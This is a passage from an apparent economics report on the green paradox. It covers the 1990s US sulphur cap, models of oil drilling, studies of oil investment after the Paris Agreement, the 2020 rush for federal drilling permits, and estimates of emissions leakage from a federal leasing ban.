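| Phase I units | 10.5 | 9.7 | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| Other units | 5.1 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| Total | 15.6 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 11.9 |

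Emissions at Phase I units fell by about 18 percent between 1990 and 1994, before the cap took effect. The announcement could still have caused a green paradox if emissions would have fallen faster without it, and there was a good reason for them to fall anyway. Ellerman and Montero (1998), in *The declining trend in sulfur dioxide emissions*, found that the decline from 1985 to 1993 came mainly from cheaper rail transport, which let midwestern plants burn low-sulphur western coal, and had little to do with the law. In Di Maria and colleagues' data, the average rail rate per ton-mile was 30 percent lower after the law than before it.

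The fall in emissions was unexpected. When Congress debated the law, forecasters predicted a rise throughout the 1990s, according to Ellerman, Joskow and colleagues (2009) in *The Pre-1995 Trend in SO2 Emissions*. Between 1985 and 1994, plants avoided 3.6 million tons of emissions by using cleaner fuel and running their cleaner units more, and Ellerman and Dubroeucq attribute about half of that to cheaper rail transport. The best evidence against a green paradox is therefore the comparison between plants, which adjusts for rail costs when measuring sulphur, rather than the national total.

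The table also gives a rough upper limit on leakage. In 1995, Phase I units cut their emissions by 2.7 million tons, while emissions from units still outside the cap rose by 0.3 million tons. Even if the cap caused all of that increase, the leakage rate was only about 11 percent. Emissions from those units had been growing before 1995, so the cap may not have caused all of it.

### What held the plants back

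*Should we be worried about the green paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2014) concludes that market conditions and other regulation "largely prevented" a green paradox. Its 2012 draft said "prevented". Of the market conditions, long-term contracts have the most direct support. Power companies have to keep their plants supplied, and a boiler works best with the type of coal it was designed for, so companies signed contracts that lasted about ten years on average. Spot purchases grew from 10 to 20 percent of coal transactions over the period. Companies with contracts at an agreed price gain little when spot prices fall, which fits the finding that only plants with large spot purchases burned more coal.

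But contracts cannot be the whole explanation. Di Maria and colleagues cite evidence that several Phase I companies aggressively renegotiated their contracts before 1995 to get coal with less sulphur. Those companies could presumably have asked for more coal too, if they had wanted it.

Power companies probably had little use for extra coal, even at a lower price. Most coal plants ran at more than 80 percent of capacity, and enlarging an old plant for four years of cheap fuel made no sense. People don't use much more electricity when it gets slightly cheaper. Cheaper coal might have displaced some gas power, but coal would have had to become far cheaper to displace nuclear power. State regulators also based electricity prices on costs, so a company could not count on keeping its fuel savings.

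Local air rules are a weaker explanation. Di Maria and colleagues acknowledge that state limits on Phase I plants were generous and seldom binding, and Ellerman and Dubroeucq say that the older limits no longer constrained most units once the cap applied. Di Maria and colleagues also tested whether Phase I plants in states with strict sulphur rules bought cleaner coal than other Phase I plants, and found no clear difference.

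Phase I plants did respond to another kind of state regulation. Where state utility commissions required companies to submit their plans for meeting the cap in advance, plants bought spot coal with a further 0.15 to 0.26 pounds less sulphur per million Btu. The requirement had no visible effect on how much coal they burned. In their follow-up, Di Maria and colleagues recommend that governments set milestones or ask for such plans whenever they announce a policy well before it starts.

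The case therefore departs from the theory's usual assumption that cheaper fuel raises emissions. Mine owners may well have cut their prices because of a future cap, but emissions rise only if buyers can use the cheaper fuel and want to. The evidence from power plants is more persuasive than the follow-up's attempt to prove that a green paradox is smaller when demand responds less to price. The proof shows only that owners extract less at the start in that case, which is true even without a cap, because first-year extraction in the basic model is rD × S, which falls as the demand elasticity D falls.

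### How far coal can stand in for oil

Sinn's argument depends on a sizeable resource rent, and abundant American coal earns little rent, so the lack of a rush to burn it is weak evidence of how oil producers would behave. The fall in coal prices is somewhat puzzling, because a mine that barely covers its costs has little room to cut prices. Prices may have fallen because the owner of an existing mine has already paid for the shafts and machinery, and will keep selling as long as the price covers wages and other running costs.

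Sulphur is also easier to avoid than carbon. The dirtiest coal contains about ten times as much sulphur as the cleanest, while carbon dioxide per unit of heat differs between types of coal by only a little over 10 percent. Di Maria and colleagues say that plants can respond to both kinds of cap in very similar ways, by buying permits, switching fuels or cleaning the exhaust. But a company can meet a sulphur cap by switching to cleaner coal and still burn as much coal as ever, whereas switching coal does little to cut carbon. A carbon cap therefore threatens the sales of every coal owner and should produce a stronger announcement effect.

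The lessons about buyers apply better to oil. Drivers respond slowly to cheaper petrol, and American refineries ran at an average of 89 percent of capacity between 1985 and 2011, so they could not process much more crude at short notice. But refineries can buy freely on the spot market, unlike most coal plants in 1990. Oil that Americans don't burn can also be sold abroad, whereas the Acid Rain Program covered a nearly closed market.

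Di Maria and colleagues have drawn different conclusions about climate policy from the same results. Their 2012 paper ends by warning that buyers in countries with fast-growing energy demand and no strict policies would be much better placed to use cheap fuel. In a summary for the economics website VoxEU, they wrote that a green paradox from domestic emissions was unlikely in industrialised countries and that leakage abroad was the greater danger. They are more certain that the time between announcing a limit and imposing it matters. Four years was too short for a power company to build anything new, but an oil company that expects a limit in fifteen years has time to drill more wells or decide they are no longer worth drilling.

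## The Paris Agreement and investment by oil companies: hurry or retreat?

The Paris Agreement gave oil companies the long notice that American coal plants never had. In December 2015 almost every country agreed to limit global warming, and many later announced emissions targets for the following decades. The agreement sets no cap on oil, but anyone who believed the pledges had to expect the world to buy less of it in the 2030s and 2040s.

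Sinn's argument predicts that oil companies would pump faster if they expected weaker demand. The main reply is the disinvestment effect. Wells and platforms take years to pay for themselves, so companies that expect weaker demand build fewer of them, and output can fall before demand does.

Theorists had made the point before Paris. *Fossil Fuel Extraction and Climate Policy* (Österle 2012) adds exploration costs to a model like Sinn's, in which owners start with a known stock of fuel. A rising tax on their profits then reduces total extraction, because exploration earns less. Emissions can still rise at first, especially if the tax starts low and climbs fast. *Breakthrough Renewables and the Green Paradox* (van der Ploeg 2018) finds a similar effect for subsidies to clean energy research. Owners extract faster before the breakthrough, but they explore less and leave more oil in the ground.

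### Kellogg's model of drilling

To compare the sizes of the two effects, Kellogg (2024), in *The End of Oil*, built a model of the world oil market in which companies choose how many wells to drill. A finished well costs nothing to run and produces a little less each year. Drilling one more well costs more when companies are already drilling a lot, which fits several studies of rig prices. Let

- V be the value today of all the oil a new well will produce,
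- C be the cost of drilling one more well, which rises with the pace of drilling, and
- M be the resource rent, the value of keeping the site to drill later.

Companies drill until V = C + M. An expected fall in demand lowers V, because the well will sell its later barrels for less, and that discourages drilling today. It also lowers M, because waiting is less attractive, and that encourages drilling today. If V falls by more than M, the disinvestment effect is larger and companies drill less today.

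How far V falls depends on how much of a well's value comes late in its life. If its output shrinks by a share k each year, the owner discounts future income at a rate r, and the price stays constant, the share of the well's value earned after T years is ((1 − k) / (1 + r))^T. With r at 9 percent, the share earned after ten years is 18 percent for an ordinary well, whose output falls 8 percent a year, and 1 percent for a shale well, whose output falls 30 percent a year.

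M depends mostly on the discount rate. If demand does not fall, producers in the model outside the core of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, drill their last wells in 2070. A rent of $150 a barrel in 2070 is worth about $37 in 2023 at a discount rate of 3 percent, but only $2.60 at 9 percent.

Kellogg sorted the world's producers into four groups. Core OPEC means Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and OPEC+ adds the other members and allies such as Russia.

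| Producers | Output in 2023 (million barrels a day) | Discount rate | Share of a new well's value earned after year 10 | Resource rent per barrel | Response to expecting the decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core OPEC | 15.4 | 3% | 32% | $30.88 | Produce more |
| Other OPEC+ | 30.4 | 9% | 18% | Under $4 | Produce less |
| Conventional oil elsewhere | 28.5 | 9% | 18% | $2.77 | Produce less |
| Shale | 8.4 | 9% | 1% | Under $4 | Almost none |

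Only core OPEC has market power in the model, so it holds some oil back to keep the price up. After the news, it produces more, partly because other producers drill less.

The rents in the table are much smaller than the $55 a barrel that Sinn calculated for 2006 because Sinn subtracted the average cost of a barrel from its price. Kellogg subtracted the cost of the most expensive well that companies choose to drill, which by his estimate was about $81 a barrel for conventional producers outside OPEC+, when oil sold for $82.49. Kellogg's method better measures what an owner gains by waiting. But he did not observe these costs; he chose cost curves that make the model reproduce drilling in 2023, then checked that their slopes were in line with published estimates.

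### When the result flips

Kellogg ran the model twice, with demand disappearing over 75 years both times. In one run, producers foresee the whole decline. In the other, they believe every six months that demand will fall no further, but it keeps falling. The difference between the results is the effect of expecting the decline.

If demand for oil does not decline, the world eventually extracts 1,624 billion barrels. A decline that surprises producers cuts this to 1,244 billion, and one they foresee cuts it to 1,185 billion. Foresight therefore lowers total extraction by 4.8 percent, or 59 billion barrels, about two years of world output. It also lowers drilling at the start by 2 percent, before demand has changed. This is the opposite of what the green paradox predicts, but the effect is small compared with the 380 billion barrels that stay in the ground even when nobody expects the decline.

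The next table shows how this result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Effect of foresight on total extraction |
|---|---|
| Best-supported inputs | −4.8% |
| All wells decline as fast as shale wells | −1.4% |
| Drilling pays off at once | +2.3% |
| More oil in the ground (2,602 billion barrels) | −7.9% |
| Less oil in the ground (1,283 billion barrels) | +4.6% |
| Every producer discounts at 9% | −6.8% |
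| Every producer discounts at 3% | +3.5% |
| Drilling pays off at once and every producer discounts at 3% | +11.0% |
| Demand disappears in 50 years | −8.5% |
| Demand disappears in 100 years | +0.1% |

Kellogg concludes that a large green paradox needs very short-lived investments and discount rates close to those on US government debt, and that neither is likely. That is fair, but either a smaller stock of oil or a low discount rate is enough on its own to produce a small one. The smaller stock looks unlikely because it leaves out all undiscovered fields, and even the larger stock in his main case is below official estimates of proven reserves. The discount rate is harder to settle. Private oil companies seem to use rates near 9 percent, but nobody can observe Saudi Arabia's rate, which Kellogg inferred to be 3 percent from its low borrowing costs.

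If the expected decline breaks up the cartel and core OPEC starts competing, total extraction is still 2.3 percent lower than if the decline came as a surprise. With more weight on early barrels, which do more climate damage, extraction is 0.7 percent higher. The model leaves out uncertainty. It also leaves out exploration and offshore platforms, which take longest to pay back and would strengthen the disinvestment effect.

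If demand starts to decline only after five years, a new well produces much of its oil before then. Drilling and extraction therefore rise at first and the oil price dips, as futures prices did when Waxman-Markey looked likely to pass. Foresight still reduces total extraction by 3.5 percent. If every producer also discounts at 9 percent, early drilling falls instead, and oil costs $84.50 in the fifth year rather than $83.18. Most oil and gas executives in a 2023 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas expected an energy transition to raise the oil price over five years.

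Nico Bauer and others reached a similar view in 2018 with two global energy models. According to *Burn now or never*, a 2024 European Central Bank working paper by Adolfsen, Heissel and colleagues, Bauer's team found that the disinvestment effect was larger than the green paradox under a wide range of policies, but that the green paradox grew stronger when policy was weak and more than ten years away.

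### A fall of 6.5 percent

These are all models, but two studies have looked at what companies spent. Both use a measure that Zacharias Sautner and colleagues built from transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers of listed companies answer analysts' questions. The measure is the share of two-word phrases in a transcript that concern climate change.

*The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment* (Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti, 2023) uses the part of the measure that covers regulation, such as mentions of a "carbon tax". Its sample runs from 2012 to 2019 and includes up to 117 listed oil and gas companies, which account for about 40 percent of world production, and between 940 and 1,500 companies outside the energy sector.

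Bogmans and colleagues first compared investment by oil and gas companies with investment by companies in other sectors, before and after the Paris Agreement. Oil and gas companies' investment fell 22.6 percent relative to the others, after adjusting for the current oil price and the companies' finances. They call this an upper bound on the agreement's effect. The American shale boom had also discouraged investment by convincing the industry that oil would be plentiful for years, and cheap oil helped companies in other sectors.

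Their preferred estimate compares oil companies with one another. It adjusts each group separately for each year, which removes the average effect of the oil price. A one standard deviation rise in exposure to climate policy goes with about 3 percent less investment at oil and gas companies and 4.9 percent more at companies in other sectors. The same rise in uncertainty about climate policy goes with about 4 percent less investment at oil companies.

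The estimate that climate policy lowered the industry's investment by 6.5 percent comes from multiplying the 3 percent by each company's rise in exposure between 2015 and 2019 and by its spending in 2015, then adding up the results. At 3 percent per standard deviation, a 6.5 percent reduction implies that exposure rose by more than two standard deviations on average, weighting companies by their spending. The big spenders whose calls changed most, many of them European, must therefore account for much of the total.

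The direction of the estimate fits Kellogg's model. However, the estimate adjusts for industry, region and year but not for lasting differences between companies. A company that always talks a lot about regulation and always invests cautiously would count as evidence that climate policy cuts investment. Bogmans and colleagues got a similar result when they used each company's exposure in earlier years to predict its current exposure, but lasting differences would affect that test too. They also found that the link between exposure and investment was no stronger after Paris than before it.

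The measure is thin, too. Even after 2015, climate regulation accounted for only about one in 7,000 two-word phrases in oil companies' calls.

### Or 30 to 40 percent more?

Adolfsen and colleagues compared fossil fuel companies only with each other. They split 103 companies into two halves by how much their earnings calls from 2010 to 2015 had discussed climate change, including physical damage and business opportunities. They tracked each company's investment, as a share of its existing property and equipment, until 2021. After Paris, this share was 30 to 40 percent higher at the companies that had discussed climate change more than at the others, after accounting for the gap that existed before.

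Among companies with a breakdown of their spending, investment in fossil fuel exploration was about 80 percent higher in the more exposed half, while other investment did not differ. The more exposed companies' emissions also rose relative to their assets, compared with those of the other half. Adolfsen and colleagues interpret these results as support for the green paradox.

However, investment fell in both groups. In the simplest version of the comparison, the less exposed companies cut their investment ratio by about 54 percent and the more exposed by about 36 percent, so the more exposed companies "invested more" only in the sense that they cut less. Adolfsen and colleagues attribute the fall to the oil price, which roughly halved after 2014. They argue that if the Paris Agreement had caused it, the more exposed companies would have made the larger cuts.

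That reasoning holds only if the two halves would otherwise have reacted alike to cheap oil, which is doubtful. The typical exposed company was four times as large and more profitable, and its share price moved less with the price of oil. But when Adolfsen and colleagues let companies of different sizes follow different trends, the gap narrowed only slightly, to about 28 percent.

They also tested for sensitivity to oil prices and reported that the effect grew a little. But the coefficient they cite applies to a company whose shares do not respond to oil prices at all. For a company with the average response, the same estimates imply a gap of about 22 percent. The test also leaves out roughly 40 percent of the companies because it requires American share prices.

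Another test used 2012, 2013 or 2014 as the date of the Paris Agreement. The gap was smaller but still clear each time. Those windows all include the years after 2015, so some gap was bound to appear, and the test provides little evidence about its cause.

### Can both be right?

The two studies differ in almost every choice that matters.

| | Bogmans and colleagues | Adolfsen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
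| Companies | Up to 117 in oil and gas production and drilling | 103, including refiners and surface coal mines |
| Years | 2012 to 2019 | 2010 to 2021 |
| Exposure | Talk of climate regulation, updated every year | Talk of climate change in general, fixed at its 2010-15 average |
| Comparison | Companies in other sectors, and oil companies with different exposure | Less exposed fossil fuel companies |
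| Adjusts for lasting differences between companies | No | Yes |
| Result | Investment 6.5% lower | Investment 30 to 40% higher than at less exposed companies |

Adolfsen and colleagues object that companies outside the energy sector make a poor comparison because cheap oil helps them. The objection is sound for the 22.6 percent figure, and Bogmans and colleagues largely concede it. It is weaker against the 6.5 percent figure, because the yearly adjustments for the oil and gas group already account for the average effect of cheap oil on that group.

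The different measures of exposure probably explain more of the disagreement. Adolfsen and colleagues would count an oil company that discussed wind farms with analysts in 2012 as exposed, but Bogmans and colleagues would not. Adolfsen and colleagues avoided the regulatory measure because it was so often zero before 2015. A large company in their exposed half could therefore have cut investment less than its smaller rivals after 2015, even if it would have invested a few percent more had regulation not come up in its calls. In that case both results hold, but neither shows that Paris made companies hurry.

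Kellogg's model offers another way to reconcile the two studies, because its runs with a five-year delay can produce either more or less early investment, depending on discount rates. But this explanation does not fit the two samples well. The producers who hurry in his model are the Gulf states, which have cheap oil and a low discount rate, and neither study covers many of them. North American and European companies account for 85 percent of the observations in the European Central Bank paper, and most of them probably resemble Kellogg's conventional and shale producers, which retreat or barely react.

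The finding of a modest retreat therefore fits the theory better, though the 6.5 percent estimate is uncertain. Either way, climate policy changed investment much less than the price of oil did. Average spending by the oil and gas companies that Bogmans and colleagues studied fell by about half between 2012-15 and 2016-19, partly because the sample changed. Neither study measured oil production.

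### Which oil stays in the ground

Gerlagh showed that a cheap enough clean fuel can leave the most expensive deposits in the ground for good. Kellogg's cost figures give a rough idea of how much oil that could be. He estimates that the cheapest new wells need a price of $5 a barrel in core OPEC, $10 in the rest of OPEC+, $20 for conventional oil elsewhere and $30 for shale. If a clean fuel could replace oil completely, no one would pay more for oil than for the clean fuel.

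- If the clean fuel costs as much as oil at $40 a barrel, all four kinds are still worth extracting and the owners merely earn less.
- At $25, shale stays in the ground, which is 8 percent of the total.
- At $15, conventional oil outside OPEC+ stays there too, and the share rises to 42 percent.
- At $8, only core OPEC's oil is worth extracting, and 76 percent stays.

*Alternative Climate Policies and Intertemporal Emissions Leakage*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, simulates this for five types of oil with different extraction costs and emissions. It measures the intertemporal leakage rate, which is the error in a forecast of total emissions cuts that ignores how producers respond. Emissions leak between years rather than between countries here, because producers who lose a sale today can cut their price and sell the same barrel later.

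The simulation compares a tax on emissions with cheaper clean fuel, better energy efficiency and a rule that fuel must contain a clean share. All four can reduce total emissions. Cheaper clean fuel speeds up emissions in the early years but can cause less leakage overall than the tax, while efficiency and blending rules delay emissions but can cause more leakage than the tax. A likely reason is that a cheap substitute permanently caps the price of oil, whereas with efficiency the price can eventually rise enough to make expensive deposits worth opening. Leakage generally falls as the policies get stricter, which fits the illustration above.

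### What changes when the limit is on drilling

A limit on supply affects Kellogg's sum, V = C + M, differently than falling demand does, and the effect depends on the details of the rule. If a government announces that every well must close in ten years, for example, an ordinary new well loses about 18 percent of its value, so companies have good reason to start drilling less right away.

If the government instead announces a ban on new wells and exempts existing ones, a well drilled before the deadline keeps its full value, while an undrilled site becomes worthless. V stays the same, or rises if the ban pushes up the oil price, and M disappears, so companies have a reason to hurry and none to retreat. By Kellogg's figures, if the ban covered all conventional oil outside OPEC+, losing a rent of $2.77 a barrel would raise drilling by only about 5 percent, because costs climb quickly as companies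 compete for rigs. A ban on a smaller area could cause a much bigger rush, since rigs can move in from elsewhere. Companies can also collect permits without drilling, as they did on US federal land in 2020.

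## Drilling on US federal land, 2020-2021: a rush for permits before an expected ban

The climate bill, the sulphur cap and the Paris Agreement all acted on demand for fuel, but in 2020 American oil companies faced a possible limit on supply. Joe Biden, then seeking the Democratic nomination for president, told a crowd in New Hampshire on 9 February that there would be "no more drilling on federal lands, period." Federal land and waters supplied almost a quarter of American oil that year, according to Scientific American's *Fulfilling Pledge to Ban Federal Drilling Proves Difficult for Biden Administration*. If companies believed Biden, they had nine months to prepare before the election.

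To drill on federal land, a company first buys a lease on a tract at auction. The lease gives it ten years to start producing and then lasts as long as the wells produce. The company also needs a permit for each well from the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages federal oil and gas. In 2020 a permit ran for two years, and the bureau usually extended it for two more. Biden's campaign proposed to end both new leases and new permits (Richards 2020, *Wary of Biden win, drillers rush for permits*). A ban on new leases would still let companies drill land they already held, but a ban on new permits would stop them once their existing permits ran out, so they had most to gain from collecting permits.

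### The rush

The clearest early figures are for the Permian Basin, the oil field under western Texas and southeastern New Mexico. They come from a Reuters report that the industry website UGcenter carried in August 2020.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal permits in the Permian | 265 | 1,068 | 974 by 24 August |
| Federal permits in the 90 days to 24 August | 11 | 225 | 404 |
| Federal share of all well permits in New Mexico's part of the Permian | 60% | 60% | about 85% |

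At the pace of those first eight months, companies would have received about 1,500 federal permits in the Permian in 2020, 40 percent more than in 2019. Nationally, permitting sped up as the election approached. Brown and Bussewitz analysed federal data for the Associated Press in January 2021 and found that companies filed more than 3,000 applications in a three-month period that included the election. Officials approved almost 1,400 in that period, more than in any other three-month period of Donald Trump's term. They approved over 4,700 in 2020 as a whole, a rate last seen in the early 2010s, when oil cost about twice as much.

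EOG Resources, a Texas company, received the most permits in 2020, with 1,024. It got 549 of them from September on, at more than twice the monthly rate of earlier in the year. Devon Energy came second with more than 500.

### Was it the election?

Faster approvals under Trump could explain some of the increase. The bureau took almost 140 days on average to process a completed application in the last year of the Obama administration and 44 days in the 2019 fiscal year. This change may well account for the jump from 265 Permian permits in 2018 to 1,068 in 2019, which came before Biden's promise and was larger than any increase in 2020.

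They explain the surge of late 2020 less well. Most of the gain in speed had come by 2019, yet the federal share of New Mexico's permits did not change between 2018 and 2019. That share jumped in 2020, while permits on nearby state and private land, with similar geology, fell. Companies, which decide when to apply, also submitted more applications. In New Mexico, applications for federal permits more than doubled in the second half of 2020, according to Capital & Main's *New Mexico Drilling Permits Skyrocketed Under Trump, State's Climate Future at Risk*.

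The companies gave different explanations to different audiences. A Devon spokeswoman told the Associated Press that the permits came from a long-term strategy, not a political calculation. But Devon's chief executive had told analysts in August that the company was "proactively managing risks" by stockpiling, and in October a vice president said that its permits covered nearly all the drilling it wanted to do "over the next presidential term." EOG told Capital & Main that it had been building a backlog for years to keep its plans flexible. That is partly true, since EOG also filed nearly 4,000 permits with Wyoming's state regulator in each of 2018 and 2019, but it doesn't explain why the company's federal permits came so much faster after August.

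A similar rush in Colorado also supports the political explanation. In 2018, voters there considered a proposal to keep new wells farther from buildings. The number of permits was 165 percent higher in the second half of that year than in the first, and at least nine producers collected more than two years' supply of permits.

Even companies that thought a ban unlikely had reason to stock up on permits. The head of Matador Resources told analysts in July 2020 that the chances of losing the right to drill on its leases were "fairly slim", but Matador's new federal permits in its two main New Mexico counties were already 149 percent above the total for 2019. A permit cost about $10,000 to $11,000, while a single shale well costs several million dollars. All 4,700 permits of 2020 together cost the industry roughly $50 million.

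### Permits instead of wells

Drilling fell sharply while permits accumulated. The pandemic had cut demand for oil, and the price stayed near $40 a barrel. The number of rigs drilling new wells in the United States set record lows for 15 weeks in a row, and in late August it was 71 percent lower than a year earlier.

Kellogg's model implies that companies expecting a ban on new wells should hurry to drill. But a permit preserves the value of an undrilled site for two years, or four with an extension, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a well. A company with enough permits can therefore wait for a better oil price, so the chance to stockpile them probably made early drilling less likely.

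Some companies may still have drilled early. EOG's chief executive said in September 2020 that the company was increasing its drilling on federal land that year. A company with both federal and private sites in the same field can drill the federal ones first and save the private ones, which no president can close. That would temporarily raise federal output without raising the total. Because the industry was shutting down most of its rigs, this shift is more plausible than an increase in total drilling.

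### The pause of January 2021

On 27 January 2021, a week after taking office, Biden ordered the Interior Department to pause new oil and gas leases on federal land and waters while it reviewed the leasing programme. The order covered much less than he had promised. Zachary (2021), an economic consultant, pointed out in evidence to Congress (*Written Testimony of Laura Zachary*) that companies could still get permits to drill on 13.9 million acres onshore and 9.3 million offshore that they had leased but not drilled. For a short time officials in Washington had to sign off on permits that local offices normally approve, but the government still approved 687 permits in February and March, 126 of them for the Gulf of Mexico.

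The Biden administration had approved 2,141 drilling permits by mid-July 2021, slightly fewer than the 2,189 that the Trump administration approved in the same months of 2020 (Richards, 2021, *Biden paused leasing. Oil boomed anyway*). Many of the 2021 approvals were probably for applications left over from the rush. In April, officials told the Senate that companies had another 5,600 applications waiting and nearly 8,000 approved permits they had not used (S&P Global, 2021, *US Interior approves more than 500 drilling permits during leasing ban*).

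In June, a federal judge in Louisiana ordered an end to the pause, and the government resumed sales in November with an auction of 1.7 million acres in the Gulf of Mexico. The Interior Department's review, published that month, did not propose a ban on new leases. The ban on permits that companies had prepared for never came, and by July 2023 the Biden administration had approved 8,072 permits, against 8,293 over a comparable period under Trump, according to Oil & Gas Watch, a news site that follows the industry.

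### Did the rush raise output?

Onshore crude oil output from federal land rose from less than 0.8 million barrels a day in 2020 to a record 1.7 million in 2024, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Onshore crude oil production on federal lands has increased in recent years* (2025). Most of the growth came from New Mexico's part of the Permian, where companies had collected most of the permits.

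But there are two reasons to doubt that the stockpile caused much of this growth. The government kept issuing permits, so a company that had skipped the rush could still get one in 2021. The oil price also rose from about $40 in August 2020 to $75 by July 2021. *How Much Would Expanding Federal Oil and Gas Leasing Increase Global Carbon*, a 2024 Resources for the Future brief by the economist Brian Prest, estimates that a 10 percent rise in the oil price eventually raises drilling on federal land by 8 percent. On that estimate, a lasting rise from $40 to $75 would increase drilling by about 65 percent. The rush could still have had a small effect, because national totals do not show which wells used permits from 2020.

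The stockpile would have mattered much more if Biden had banned new permits. Companies drilled an average of 1,760 wells a year on federal land between 2014 and 2023, so 8,000 unused permits would last about four and a half years at that rate. That is an upper limit for several reasons:

- Not every permit is for a site worth drilling. Analysts at S&P Global counted only about 3,200 stockpiled wells in March 2021, which is less than two years' supply.
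- The permits expired after two years, and a government that wanted to stop drilling could refuse to extend them. The head of Cimarex Energy warned investors of this in August 2020.
- Small companies had fewer permits. Executives at EOG and Devon said that theirs would last at least four years, but independent producers told Reuters, in a report carried by Hart Energy, that they could not afford to stockpile.

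The rush would therefore have delayed the effect of a permit ban on the largest producers by about two years. A lasting ban would still have worked, but a one-year moratorium would have done almost nothing.

Companies can now protect themselves for longer, because federal permits approved since July 2025 last four years, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *FY 2026 Application for Permit to Drill Status Report* (2026). A permit approved in the last weeks of one presidential term will therefore cover almost all of the next without an extension. E&E News' *Oil drilling permits surge under Trump* reported that companies received 4,483 permits between 20 January and 7 October 2025, 73 percent more than in the same months of 2024, but analysts doubted that output would rise soon because oil prices were low.

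### From New Mexico to Texas

If a ban had stopped federal drilling, some rigs would have moved to other land. The Permian is the obvious place to look for this leakage, because the same companies often work on both sides of the border between New Mexico and Texas. About half of the oil from New Mexico's part of the basin came from federal land in 2020, while all Texan output came from private and state land.

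In March 2021, Golding and Patel, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimated the effect on the basin in *Anticipated federal restrictions would slow Permian Basin production*. They compared two possible policies with no change in policy. The table gives the differences in barrels a day at the end of 2025. The gain in Texas is the loss to New Mexico minus the loss to the basin.

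| Policy | New Mexico loses | Texas gains | The basin loses | Share replaced by Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new leases and slower permits | 400,000 | 170,000 | 230,000 | 43% |
| No new permits or extensions from 2023 | 800,000 | 310,000 | 490,000 | 39% |

Texas therefore replaces about 40 percent of what New Mexico loses. The leakage from federal land itself would be higher, because the New Mexico figure includes extra drilling on private and state land there. Golding and Patel expected Texas to gain more drilling jobs than New Mexico lost, probably because federal wells produce more on average, so replacing them takes more wells.

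However, these are scenarios, and Golding and Patel based their assumption that rigs would move on companies' public statements. Executives who want to reassure investors have a reason to say they can move easily. Moving also costs money, since the federal government took a royalty of 12.5 percent of the revenue from onshore wells, while private and state owners often took 16.67 to 25 percent. Some small companies have all their land in one area. In Wyoming's Powder River Basin, federal and private land are so mixed that it is hard to drill anywhere without touching federal oil.

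No ban came, so nobody has observed this leakage. In 2020, companies in New Mexico did the opposite, shifting their permit applications from private and state land to the federal land that the ban would have covered.

### Prest's estimates of net emissions

Producers elsewhere in the world would also respond to a federal limit, because it would change the oil price. Prest built a model of American oil and gas supply to estimate the total effect. The model treats federal and other land separately and allows for the years between selling a lease and producing from it. Prest used it in a 2020 working paper, *Supply-Side Reforms to Oil and Gas Production on Federal Lands*, to simulate a permanent ban on new leases.

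The ban would reduce emissions from federal oil and gas by an average of more than 300 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year between 2020 and 2050. Other producers would replace much of that supply, so the world's emissions would fall by only about 100 million tons a year, or roughly 2 percent of US energy emissions. Estimates of this global reduction range from 85 to 147 million tons, depending mainly on how strongly buyers respond to a higher price.

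In his 2021 testimony to Congress (*Written Testimony of Dr. Brian Prest*), Prest estimated a leakage rate between 50 and 75 percent. According to Resources for the Future's account of the model, other land in the United States would replace nearly 25 of every 100 barrels cut, and the rest of the replacement would come from abroad. Leakage is high because federal land and waters supply less than 3 percent of the world's oil, so nearly all producers are outside the limit. In his 2024 brief, Prest used a rate of 57 percent, with a plausible range of 36 to 79 percent. At 57 percent, each federal barrel left in the ground reduces emissions by about 0.185 tons.

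The domestic share is lower than in the Dallas scenarios, but the two figures cover different areas. Prest's covers all federal land and the Gulf of Mexico, where a company can't move its rig to a private field next door. The Dallas figure covers a single basin where companies can move their rigs to nearby private land.

Other estimates vary widely. A 2018 study co-written by Peter Erickson of the Stockholm Environment Institute found that a ban on new leases would cut emissions by only 39 million tons a year. A 2020 study published by the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, found that a ban would raise emissions by 58 million tons. Prest showed that this rise depends on odd assumptions. The industry study assumed that coal power stations that had announced their closure would stay open, but only if the ban took effect. It also seemed to find no change in emissions from oil,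 even though it predicted that the oil price would rise by about 2.5 percent. Prest calculated that this price rise alone would cut emissions from oil by 78 to 196 million tons a year.

Major producers' oil differs too little in emissions per barrel for leakage to make total emissions rise, though some critics argue that it could if the replacement oil is dirtier. Prest cites estimates of 0.48 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent per barrel, from well to exhaust pipe, for light Permian oil and 0.49 to 0.51 tons for Russian and Saudi oil. With 57 percent leakage, the replacement oil would have to emit about 0.84 tons a barrel to cancel the benefit.

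Prest's model underestimated onshore federal oil output. He expected it to stay below 0.9 million barrels a day until 2030 even without a ban, because he started from the very low prices of mid-2020. Actual output was almost twice that by 2024. A ban could therefore have removed much more oil, and his estimate of 100 million tons may be too low. The error barely affects the leakage rate, which depends on how buyers and other producers respond to prices.

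In *Partners, Not Rivals*, Prest used the same model to study ending federal leasing alongside fuel economy standards for cars, and found that the combination can reduce or even eliminate leakage.

### The exemption for existing leases

A ban on new leases would have taken years to reduce output, whatever the leakage. In Prest's results, which Zachary set out year by year, American oil output first falls below its normal path in the fourth year of the ban, and gas output in the seventh. In the second year oil output is slightly higher than normal, by up to 20,000 barrels a day, because the ban raises the price a little while everyone can still drill.

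The delay comes from grandfathering. Companies often wait until the eighth to tenth year of a lease before they drill, and the Trump administration had issued nearly 5,000 leases covering almost 10 million acres between 2017 and 2019, so drilling on them could start as late as 2029. In the Delaware Basin, the part of the Permian where most New Mexico drilling happens, the data company Enverus estimated that a leasing ban put only 5 to 7 percent of the remaining drilling sites at risk. Bloomberg Government's *Oil, Gas Industry Stockpiled Drilling Leases Before Biden 'Pause'* (2021) reports that companies were producing on less than half of the 26 million acres they had leased by late 2019, although some of that land may hold no oil worth extracting.

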